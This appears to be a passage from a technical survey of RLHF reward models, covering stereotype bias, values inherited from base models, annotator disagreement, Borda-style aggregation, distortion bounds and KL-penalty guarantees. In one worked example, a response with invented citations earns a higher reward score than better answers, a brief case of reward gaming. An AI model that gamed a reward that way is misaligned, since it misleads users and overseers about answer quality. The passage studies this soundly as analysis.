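The models differed in their patterns of stereotyping. UltraRM was among the most accurate on BBQ, but on another dataset, StereoSet, it gave its highest score to stereotyped sentences more often than to sentences that contradicted the stereotype. Beaver and two of the OpenAssistant models favoured irrelevant sentences on StereoSet about as often as either of these two kinds, which may reflect a failure to understand the text more than a social bias.

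Elle tried to steer reward models toward a group's preferences by describing the group in the prompt in three ways, such as an instruction to answer as a member of that group. The effects were small, and most reward models aligned better with the group without the description. On StereoSet, adding the description made two of the five models tested more likely to reward stereotypes and one less likely. Prompting may have little effect because a reward model that learned one score from everyone's pooled choices may not represent each group's preferences separately.

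The seven reward models tested belong to an older generation, from around 2023, and Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. The tests also used fixed answers, whereas people mostly ask chatbots for free text. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, cite evidence that findings from one format need not carry over to the other. A reward model's score for "strongly agree" is therefore a poor guide to how it would score a careful explanation of a political dispute.

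### Values inherited from the pretrained model

Two developers could use the same annotators, instructions and prompts and still get different rewards. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They used the models to score possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

The main case study used a psychological dictionary with two categories. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern individual goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. Across 27 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, which suggests that word familiarity alone doesn't explain it.

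The difference had an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.40 to 0.43, so the two families' rankings overlap a great deal. If the rankings are normally distributed, a d of 0.4 means that a ranking drawn from the family with the higher average will be higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time.

The researchers also searched every token that both families share to see which answers training would favour most. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring tokens for Gemma-based models were communion words and none were agency words. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3.

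Size might explain some of this, since three of the four Gemma-based reward models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. But Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities of two models much closer in size, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The split appeared both before and after developers trained these models to follow instructions.

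The split also appeared in the implicit reward that would turn one model into the other. The researchers used their weighted log-ratio to compare three sizes of Gemma with seven Llama models. In all 21 pairings, the implicit reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love". The gap generally grew with the size of either model. This comparison used a single question, but it makes model size an unlikely explanation for the difference between the families.

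A policy trained with DPO does not necessarily have the same lean in its implicit reward, because that reward leaves out whatever the policy shares with its reference policy. The policy's behaviour still has the lean, because the reference policy already has it and a KL penalty discourages training from moving away from the reference. With an explicit reward model, an inherited lean can enter training through both the reward and the reference policy.

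### How much preference data reduces the difference

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the same two small models, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. The Gemma-based model came to score words such as "choice" more highly, while the Llama-based model did so for words such as "families".

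The amount of data mattered more than its source. The researchers repeated the training with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, and it took roughly 100,000 or more to remove most of the difference. This is encouraging for a developer with a large dataset, but the result comes from only one comparison, on two kinds of value.

When the researchers added a reward model built on Qwen, it preferred communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based model did. The gap between the Qwen-based model and the other two remained after training on about 100,000 pairs. The researchers also examined Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models from another group, which still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That training included a term that preserved the models' ability to generate text, which may also have preserved their leanings.

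The researchers' own experiments used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training all the weights might remove more of the difference with the same data. Labels directly about the values in question might also remove more of it than general chat preferences do, but the experiments varied only the amount and source of general data.

One-word answers are also a narrow test. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in longer responses, which they call preliminary evidence. It is still unknown how a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" affects advice about a job offer or a family argument.

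### Changing only who the prompt is about

A reward model can also treat people differently when the response is the same. Demir and colleagues tested this on a recent reward model built on Qwen, using 1,737 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as black or white, or as female or male. In each pair, the difference should not have affected the answer, as with a request for cooking instructions.

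The researchers generated 16 responses to each prompt and kept those that needed no changes to fit the other version. They then scored each response under both prompts:

| Result | White compared with black | Male compared with female |
|---|---|---|
| How often the first version gave a higher score | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Average difference in score | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Average difference for responses written for the first version | 0.331 | 0.379 |
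| Average difference for responses written for the second version | 0.153 | 0.088 |

Much of the difference in the first two rows would not affect training. The researchers used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. If every response to a prompt about a man gains 0.24, their order and the gaps between them stay the same. A constant shift also cancels in the standard penalised objective.

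It could still do harm if a developer kept only the training examples with rewards above a fixed threshold, because more of the examples kept would come from prompts about white people and men, even if the responses were identical.

The last two rows matter for training because they show a difference that does not cancel. A response scored relatively better under the kind of prompt it was written for. For gender, moving from the female prompt to the male one raised the scores of responses written for men by 0.29 more than those of responses written for women. By the Bradley–Terry formula, two responses that tied under the female prompt would become a 57% to 43% choice under the male one. For race, the corresponding choice would be about 54% to 46%. (The percentages are original calculations.)

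Training appeared to build on this difference. Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on text with no references to people, then trained it with GRPO on the reward model's scores. The small model's responses became more helpful by the reward model's measure, but AI judges found that the small model treated the two versions of a prompt less equally. Some responses acquired stereotypes, changes in tone or irrelevant remarks about race or gender.

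The researchers also tested methods that penalised the policy for earning different rewards on the two versions of the prompt. The most successful swapped the demographic words in a response and scored it under the other prompt, so that both sets of responses had the same scorer. All the methods slowed the growth of unequal treatment, but none prevented it.

The prompt-swap test used only one reward model, and the study does not trace the cause of that model's sensitivity. Annotators may have judged similar answers differently depending on who had asked. The sensitivity may also have come from the base model, Qwen, or from an interaction between Qwen and the annotators' labels. Repeating the test with reward models trained on the same labels but built on different base models would help separate these explanations.

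### What more preference data can correct

If an important group is missing or underrepresented among the annotators, the developer can correct this by recruiting members of that group, but not by collecting more labels from the existing annotators. Suppose a group makes up 20% of users but supplies only 2% of the labels. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same pool gives a more precise estimate of that pool's preferences, but the group still supplies only 2% of the labels. The developer has to know who the annotators are to notice the problem.

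Extra labels won't fix bad instructions either. If annotators follow the instructions, more labels will only teach the reward model to apply them more accurately. Labels from people who don't work under those instructions can expose a disagreement, as OpenAI's survey did on political and sexual content. Someone with authority over the instructions must then decide whether to change them.

Correcting a narrow choice of prompts requires broader ones, preferably including some that users or annotators propose. Filtering is easier to reverse if the developer has kept the original labels. For example, the condensed CoVal set dropped the request for Islamic context. Another researcher can recover it from the full set, but not by training further on the condensed one.

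Preference data can only partly correct the pretrained model's influence. The experiments with Llama and Gemma suggest that enough data can reduce a known difference, but the Qwen results suggest that the amount needed varies between models. Comparing base models would also miss a bias that Llama, Gemma and Qwen all learned from similar text, because their reward models would agree. Finding a shared bias requires human judgments on questions where the developer suspects one.

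A developer can use differences between base models to choose which questions to ask annotators. Reward models built on different base models but trained on the same labels will sometimes disagree about a response. These disagreements show where the labels don't determine the answer, so it depends on the pretrained model. Asking annotators about these cases should be more useful than collecting another random batch of labels, though none of the experiments here tested this.

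New labels may not be the best remedy for problems with demographic wording. If annotators also respond to the wording, their labels will reproduce the problem. A developer can instead require equal treatment during training, as Demir and colleagues tried to do, but must first decide which prompts deserve the same answer, which the researchers acknowledge is a contestable value judgment. In their study, an AI model made this judgment for each pair of prompts, following a policy they had developed with domain experts.

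## Disagreement among annotators and how it is combined

Annotators' labels will still conflict after a developer has chosen the annotators, instructions and prompts, but training requires a single signal. Fitting a reward model resolves every conflict with a formula, so a developer can favour one group of people over another without noticing. How much this matters depends on how often annotators disagree, what they disagree about and how strongly they feel.

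### How often annotators disagree, and why

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets of human judgments of responses, mostly to requests from real users. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response out of five, and the researchers treated the difference between two scores as a preference. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this test, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement.

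Careless mistakes could account for much of this disagreement. If four annotators each independently pick the better response 90% of the time, they will not all agree on 34% of pairs (an original calculation). Mistakes less easily explain the pairs on which some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. These made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

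The researchers also read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair could have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
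| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than mistakes. The table supports this, though the researchers agreed only moderately when assigning causes (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A single judgment from each annotator also cannot show whether a label reflects a settled taste or is unstable in the way described earlier.

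How a developer should respond depends on the cause of the disagreement. If a prompt has two valid readings, the model can ask which one the user meant. If annotators disagree about whether a response contains an error, a fact-checker can check. But no further evidence will settle whether advice on choosing a necklace, one of the disputed examples, should be 53 words long or 356.

### Whether reward models register the disagreement

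Developers commonly reduce annotators' labels for each pair to a majority vote before training. A pair that split annotators three to two then looks the same as a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models with and without this step, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

One reward model learned to predict the annotators' combined scores on HelpSteer2. Its scores for the two responses in a pair differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on a winner. The average difference was 1.34 points when they strongly disagreed, which was larger than the 0.86 points when most of them called the pair a tie.

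The researchers then tested whether a small gap between the rewards for two responses could signal that annotators disagreed about them. They measured how often a pair on which annotators disagreed had a smaller gap than a pair on which they agreed, where guessing would give 0.5. Every reward model that gave a single score fell below 0.5, including two large public ones. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote made no real difference.

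AI judges have the same weakness. On MultiPref, an AI judge declared a winner in 74% of pairs on which annotators diverged and 73% of pairs on which they agreed. When annotators split over whether a model should answer or refuse, the judge chose the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. In another benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found six ambiguous prompts to which one of the models had replied with a clarifying question. The model that asked lost on five of them. A developer who relied on such a benchmark would have a reason to train the model not to ask clarifying questions.

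### Prompts with more than one acceptable answer

Asking annotators which response is better can also make them appear to disagree when they would be happy with either. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark responses as acceptable or not. The study used 107 prompts based on Malaysian online discussions, with three responses to each prompt, judged by three of the participants. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the responses were each acceptable to a majority.

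The paper uses the date of Malaysia's independence to illustrate the problem. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 with the addition of Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. If a developer kept only the more popular answer, training would treat the other as a failure.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence of cultural differences than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If each rating were an independent draw with that probability of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have at least two majority-accepted responses (an original calculation). The result therefore follows from the high acceptance rate. Evidence that the extra answers reflect different cultural viewpoints has to come from the participants' written reasons, which the researchers also collected.

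An annotator may find two answers acceptable and still prefer one, so a reward that ranks them isn't necessarily wrong. But a forced choice doesn't record how acceptable the annotator found the rejected answer.

### What one reward does with a divided population

Combining annotators' choices also hides how strongly some people prefer a response. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A by 2 units of utility and 40% prefer response B by 6. Each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with choice sharpness s = 1, so the probability of picking A is σ(s × the person's utility gap). The example and its figures are original calculations.

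| Group | Share of people | Utility of A minus B | Probability of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | 2 | 88.1% |
| Minority | 40% | −6 | 0.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | −1.2 on average | 52.9% |

The pooled choices favour A, so a single Bradley–Terry reward puts A ahead by log(0.529/0.471), or about 0.12. Average utility favours B by 1.2.

The error arises because the probability of choosing B cannot exceed 100%, however strongly someone prefers it. The minority already picks B almost every time, so raising its utility gap from 6 to 60 would lower the pooled preference for A by only a tenth of a percentage point. If people chose less sharply, their choices would better reflect how strong their preferences are. With s = 0.5, the pooled preference for A falls to 45.8% and the reward correctly favours B, because the majority now picks B by mistake more often while the minority still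 rarely picks A.

### The link to the Borda count

When there are more than two responses, the ranking also depends on which ones people compared. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain this through the Borda count, a voting rule. They credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with bringing the result to RLHF.

A response's Borda score is its average chance of winning against another response z drawn from the same pool:

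Borda(y) = average over z of P(y preferred to z).

Suppose the reward model can give every response its own score and has unlimited data. At the best fit, a small change to any one score must leave the average loss unchanged. For each response y, this condition works out as

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y).

The left side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward. This holds even when no single set of rewards can reproduce people's choices. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove the same for DPO in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. When annotators disagree, the implicit reward of a policy trained with DPO therefore ranks responses by how often they win comparisons, which can differ from the ranking by average utility.

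The Borda count tends to favour a broadly acceptable response over one that some people love and others dislike. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader:

| Reader | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

With s = 1, the medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons against either of the others, so it gets the highest reward despite having the lowest average utility. Because the margin is tiny, a policy under a strong KL penalty would barely change, but one under a weak penalty would write medium summaries almost every time. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity, although someone who wanted every reader to get something would also choose the medium summary.

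Each response's score is an average over the pool of responses it is compared with, so changing the pool can change the ranking. In another of their examples, raising one response's share of the pool from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two. They also used a standard model of choice to estimate utilities for the options in 1,519 Pew survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. In all these cases the ranking can change while everyone's preferences stay the same, although survey options are not chatbot responses.

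Language models make this dependence worse by writing the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that adding close paraphrases of one response can substantially change the Bradley–Terry rewards of the other responses. Giving less weight to responses that are similar to many others fixes this, but the developer must first decide how to measure similarity.

Real reward models also depart from the Borda count because they score responses through shared features instead of fitting a separate score to each one. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a reward model with fixed features can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers. Taking a majority vote on each pair before training changes the rule again, so that responses are ranked by how many head-to-head comparisons they win.

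### What people's choices can identify

Pooled labels don't contain enough information to recover average utility, even with a better formula. The 60/40 population picks A over B 52.9% of the time, as would a population in which everyone preferred A by 0.12. Average utility favours B in the first population and A in the second, but with one anonymous label per person, the two datasets look the same. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any continuous model of how people choose, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous choices.

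They also conclude that if a developer knew each type's choice probabilities, the only ways of combining utilities that would make sense are weighted averages, up to a constant. This rules out maximin, which maximises the utility of the worst-off group. In the 60/40 example, if each group gets zero utility from the response it likes less, maximin gives A 75% of the time, which leaves both groups with an average of 1.5. Adding 10 to the majority's utility for both responses changes nobody's choices, because choices depend only on differences in utility. But the minority is now always the worse-off group, so maximin gives B every time. The average still favours B by 1.2.

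This shows that developers cannot identify who is worse off from comparisons alone. It doesn't prove that they should care only about averages. Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight, and they regard that choice as social and political.

Even averaging annotators' utilities requires a common unit. An annotator's choices depend on the utility gap between the options multiplied by s, a measure of how decisively they choose, so someone who chooses more decisively looks the same as someone who cares more. Models that assume the same s for everyone therefore give decisive annotators extra weight.

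Linking labels from the same person helps identify the mix of preferences in the population. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough under certain assumptions about the form of people's utilities. A developer could then pursue egalitarian aims as well. This depends partly on the assumptions. For instance, if utility is a fixed linear function of a response's features, no arbitrary constant can be added to it. Response times may also indicate how strongly people feel.

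### How much average utility a method can lose

A method can miss the best policy and still do reasonably well. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss using distortion, a quantity from voting theory. They scale utilities from 0 to 1 and assume that everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same sharpness s. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case and with unlimited data. A distortion of 3 means that people could get as little as a third of the best achievable average utility.

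On this scale, the gaps in the 60/40 example become 1/3 and 1, with s = 6. If each group gets zero utility from the response it likes less, the average utility is 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. A method that always gives A therefore achieves half the average utility of one that always gives B.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 2.9% of people have utility 1 for one special response and 0 for all the others, while everyone else has 0 for the special response and 0.01 for the others. With s = 6, these groups balance exactly, so every pair of responses splits people 50–50. The special response has about three times the average utility of any other, but nothing in the labels distinguishes it. If there are many responses, any method will almost always miss it. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one label per person, no method can guarantee a distortion better than

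(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

which is close to s/2 when s is large.

Nash Learning from Human Feedback replaces the reward with a game in which two policies each produce a response and the policy whose response people prefer wins. It looks for a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. This method can handle cases in which different majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A single reward would have to contradict at least one of these preferences, whereas the Nash policy gives each of the three responses some probability.

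The proof that Nash learning achieves the bound is short. Let U be average utility. Because the logistic curve is steepest at zero and flattens out, the pooled preference between two policies satisfies

P(π preferred to π′) − 1/2 ≤ s [ U(π)/4 − ℓ U(π′) ], where ℓ = (σ(s) − 1/2)/s.

Let π be the Nash policy and π′ the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero. Therefore U(π′)/U(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the unavoidable bound.

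RLHF does worse. With no KL constraint, it gives the response with the highest Borda score every time. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is always above the unavoidable level and approaches at least s, about twice that level, as s grows. It can be no greater than the square of the unavoidable bound. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis. The table applies their formulas to several values of s:

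| Choice sharpness s | How often a person picks a response of utility 1 over one of utility 0 | Unavoidable distortion, matched by Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF and DPO with no KL constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 3.01 | 9.09 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The losses are small if people are unreliable even when the stakes are highest for them, but serious if people always know what they want and some care much more than others.

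A KL constraint can make RLHF far worse. Distortion then compares a method with the best policy that stays equally close to the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses in which RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with s. Here it is with s = 10 and figures chosen for illustration:

| Response | Utility for 4,999 people in 5,000 | Utility for the other person | Average utility |
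|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 |

Suppose C appears in the comparison data 100,000 times as often as A or B. Almost every comparison involving A or B is then against C, and both nearly always lose. B wins slightly more often than A (2.5 times in 10,000 compared with 2.2) because one person in 5,000 loves it. The reward model therefore scores B above A.

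This would do no harm if the policy could move to C, which has the highest reward and the highest utility. But suppose the reference policy almost never gives C and splits its answers between A and B. A KL limit of 0.69 nats lets the policy move freely between A and B but not to C. RLHF moves the policy to B, and average utility is about 500 times lower than with A. Nash learning keeps its guarantee here because it compares policies only with others that satisfy the same constraint.

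### When the compared responses come from the reference policy

The example works only if the responses people compared differ enormously from the ones the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study RLHF with clipped rewards, meaning rewards kept within set limits. They find that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy and is not a basic property of RLHF. Let B be an upper bound on the log ratio of a response's probability in the comparison data to its probability under the reference policy. Under one representative strength of KL penalty, distortion grows roughly in proportion to s × B. When the two distributions match, distortion is at most proportional to s, which no method can improve on by more than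 a constant factor.

The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and presents the results as theoretical support for using RLHF. This is a fair answer to the exponential result. A developer can get close to a match by having annotators compare responses drawn from the reference policy, though training on a dataset of other models' responses does not guarantee this.

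The reply does not change the ordinary loss. In the 60/40 example, a reference policy that produces A and B with equal frequency matches the comparison data exactly, and the reward still favours A. Standard DPO also does not limit its implicit reward, so a guarantee that relies on clipping does not automatically apply to it.

### How minority answers disappear

Optimisation can remove a minority's answers even when everyone cares equally. In the earlier example, where six in ten people firmly want short answers and the rest firmly want long ones, the reward puts short answers ahead by 0.41. If the reference policy gives each length half the time, the best policies under the penalty are as follows (original calculations):

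| KL coefficient β | Share of short answers | People who get the length they want |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 54% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |

At β = 1, the policy happens to reproduce the population's proportions. At β = 0.1, the policy almost never gives long answers, although the reward still represents only a mild preference. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing "preference collapse". Training a policy on its own implicit reward has the same effect, since four rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to one at β = 0.25.

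The last column shows why it is hard to prevent collapse by maximising satisfaction. With one policy for everyone, always giving short answers satisfies the most people, but the same 40% are left unsatisfied every time, which the average doesn't show. Variety is also valuable in itself when one person makes many requests, such as a writer looking for ideas.

### Comparing the remedies

The summary example makes it possible to compare the main proposals directly. The table shows what each would do with perfect information and no KL penalty (original calculations):

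| Method | What it needs to know | Summary it gives | Utility for types 1, 2 and 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry reward | Pooled choices | Medium | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| Nash learning | Pooled choices | Medium | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| Maximin | Each type's utilities, with a common zero point | Medium | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| Average utility | Each type's utility gaps and its share of the population | Short or long, equally often | 2, 2, 0 | 1.33 |
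| Personal rewards | The type of each user | The user's favourite | 4, 4, 1 | 3.00 |

Developers could use Nash learning with the data they already have, because it requires no new information about people. If a majority prefers one response to each alternative, Nash learning without a penalty always gives that response, however narrow the margins. In the 60/40 example, it would always give A, as RLHF would. Its advantage is a better worst-case guarantee, and it preserves variety only when majority preferences form a cycle. Halpern and colleagues add that close paraphrases can still affect the result, although exact copies cannot.

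Maximin protects a group that would otherwise lose every time. But a developer has to decide which groups count and find a common zero point for their utilities, and that zero point cannot be inferred from comparisons. A group can then determine the policy for everyone, however small it is. In the summary example, only a medium summary gives type 3 readers any utility, so maximin selects it, which limits the other readers to a utility of 1.

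In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) describe a related problem with planning for the worst case. They use several candidate reward models to represent uncertainty about one reward, rather than different groups of people. They warn that optimising only the minimum reward across these models is often too conservative and leads to mediocre performance everywhere, so they optimise a weighted mix of the minimum and their best single estimate. A developer could mix the worst-off group's utility with the average in the same way, but would still have to choose the weights.

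Maximising average utility requires some way of telling different annotators' labels apart. Shirali and colleagues propose a correction to DPO that needs only pairs of labels known to come from the same person. It uses these pairs to estimate how much preferences vary between people and adjusts the predicted choices accordingly. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured the responses that the middle type liked best. The corrected version moved towards the responses that the other two types liked best, which had the highest average utility.

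If someone of every type labels every pair, DPO can learn the average utility exactly from the unanimous pairs alone, after a change of scale. This works because the odds that all of them pick one response, against all of them picking the other, equal e raised to the sum of their utility gaps. Shirali and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three simulated types who preferred different lengths. The implicit reward's agreement with the true average rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, unanimity becomes rarer as the number of types grows, and they prove that, with more than three types, no direct loss of this kind can use the other pairs and still guarantee the right policy. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type, average their scores and relabel the data, which uses every label but requires more training and storage.

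Distributional reward models represent disagreement among annotators without resolving it. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict a mean and a variance for each response, using all the annotators' labels, including ties and slight preferences. It picked the preferred response about as accurately as a standard reward model. When tested on detecting diverging pairs, it scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, while a version that predicted the full spread of scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Both versions clearly improved on reward models that did no better than guessing, but they would still miss many disagreements.

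A developer then has to decide what to do with the pairs the model flags. Removing them from training leaves the policy closer to the reference policy on those questions, and the reference policy has its own biases. In the summary example, an ideal distributional model would give short and long summaries a higher mean and a much higher variance than medium ones. The developer would then have to decide how much variance to accept for a higher mean.

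Other methods keep several rewards and postpone choosing between them until someone uses the model. Halpern and colleagues describe fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the population's. A system could then show several answers side by side, draft a compromise, or pick a reward at random for each request. Picking at random preserves minority answers over many requests, but a given user may get an answer that suits other people's preferences.

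Personal reward models avoid this by learning what each user wants. Training a separate model for each user would take too much data, so these methods usually describe a user with a few numbers, estimated from a handful of choices, and share the rest of the model. In the summary example they do best by a wide margin because one reader's summary doesn't affect anyone else. They help less with requests that could harm other people, because the user's preference alone should not decide the response. Halpern and colleagues also report concerns that personalisation could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. For example, a model trained on a purely personal reward would keep telling a user that bread keeps longer in the fridge if that user liked hearing it.

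## What a KL penalty can guarantee when the reward is wrong

However a developer combines annotators' labels, the reward will be wrong about some responses and for some people. Developers rely on the KL penalty to limit the resulting harm. Limiting harm could mean keeping average utility from falling far, keeping harmful responses rare, or keeping any one group from losing much. A policy can meet one of these aims without meeting the others. For example, average utility may rise under a policy that gives catastrophic advice once in a million replies and slightly better advice the rest of the time, or under one that ignores a minority.

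The penalty sets a limit of each kind, under conditions that developers can only partly check. (Apart from results credited to a source, the derivations and figures in this section are original calculations from standard inequalities.)

### How far average utility can fall

Suppose the policy exactly maximises the penalised objective, and let K be its KL divergence from the reference policy. The reference policy was also a candidate, and its penalty is zero. The optimal policy must therefore score at least as well after βK is subtracted from its average reward, so its average reward must be at least βK higher than the reference policy's.

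Because r = V + X, any gain in reward is a gain in utility plus a gain in error. Average utility can therefore fall only if the average error rises by more than βK. How fast the error can rise depends on how it is distributed over the reference policy's responses. X is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every number λ,

log E_ref[ e^(λ(X − E_ref[X])) ] ≤ λ²σ²/2.

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this condition with equality, so the condition says roughly that extreme errors are no more common than they would be under that normal distribution. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the average of a sub-Gaussian reward can shift by at most σ√(2K) when the policy moves K nats from the reference. The same proof works for the error, which gives

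change in average V ≥ βK − σ√(2K).

The right-hand side is lowest at K = σ²/(2β²), where it equals −σ²/(2β). Average true utility can therefore fall at most σ²/(2β) below the reference policy's. With σ = 1, this limit is 0.5 at β = 1 and 5 at β = 0.1.

Doubling β halves the limit, while halving σ cuts it to a quarter. This supports the view in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that improving the reward is a more direct remedy than restricting the policy. In *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026), which covers policies that learn from repeated feedback, the extra loss in the bound also grows with the square of the misspecification.

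The limit holds even if the reward is exactly backwards. Suppose r is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 and true utility is −r. The error is then 2r, so its standard deviation σ is 1. Training lowers average utility by 0.25 at β = 1 and by 2.5 at β = 0.1. Both losses are half the limit, so the limit is not very pessimistic.

These results don't guarantee that training will help. Kwa and colleagues prove that average utility grows without limit as β falls, but only if utility has no upper bound and the error is light-tailed and independent of utility. They think independence fails in practice, because responses with high error may have features that people dislike. In the bread example, response C has the largest error and the lowest utility, because its invented citations raise the reward model's score but make the answer worse.

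### Why σ is hard to measure

Any error that stays within an interval of width w is sub-Gaussian, with σ no greater than w/2. A model with a maximum response length can produce only finitely many responses, so some σ always exists. But this σ may be too large to be useful, and a developer can easily underestimate it.

In the bread example, the error is 5 for C and zero for the other responses, and the reference policy gives C one time in a thousand. The standard deviation of the error is 0.16, but the smallest σ that satisfies the definition is 1.34, because the definition gives so much weight to rare, large errors.

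| KL coefficient β | Largest possible fall in average utility, σ²/(2β) | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | +0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.81 | −0.11 |
| 0.25 | 3.61 | −1.94 |

A developer who used the standard deviation as σ would expect a fall of at most 0.05 at β = 0.25, but the real fall is almost forty times that. Sampling may not reveal the mistake, because in nine out of ten batches of 100 reference responses, C never appears and the error looks like zero.

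The reward's distribution is easier to study than the error's. In most of their tests on two open reward models, Kwa and colleagues found scores that looked light-tailed. They take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, but the tests don't give a value for σ. Mroueh points out that most reward models can output any number, so their design doesn't limit the error either.

Slightly heavier tails weaken the guarantee quickly. Mroueh also considers sub-gamma distributions, which lie between the normal and the exponential and have a second parameter, c. The average error can then shift by up to σ√(2K) + cK. Repeating the argument gives a largest fall of σ²/(2(β − c)), provided β is greater than c. With σ = 1 and c = 0.5, this is 1 at β = 1 and 5 at β = 0.6. At β = 0.5 or below, the argument gives no limit at all. (Truly heavy tails, discussed in the next section, can remove the limit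 at every β.)

### How common harmful responses can become

Average utility says little about rare disasters, so consider the harmful responses directly. Let b be their total probability under the reference policy and a their total probability under the trained policy. Sorting responses into "harmful" and "other" discards information, and this can only reduce the divergence between two distributions. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on keeping reasoning models safe, derives the resulting inequality:

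K ≥ a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Solving for the largest a that satisfies it gives the following limits:

| KL divergence in nats | Harm once in a thousand under the reference | Once in a million | Once in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 53% | 26% | 17% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 52% |

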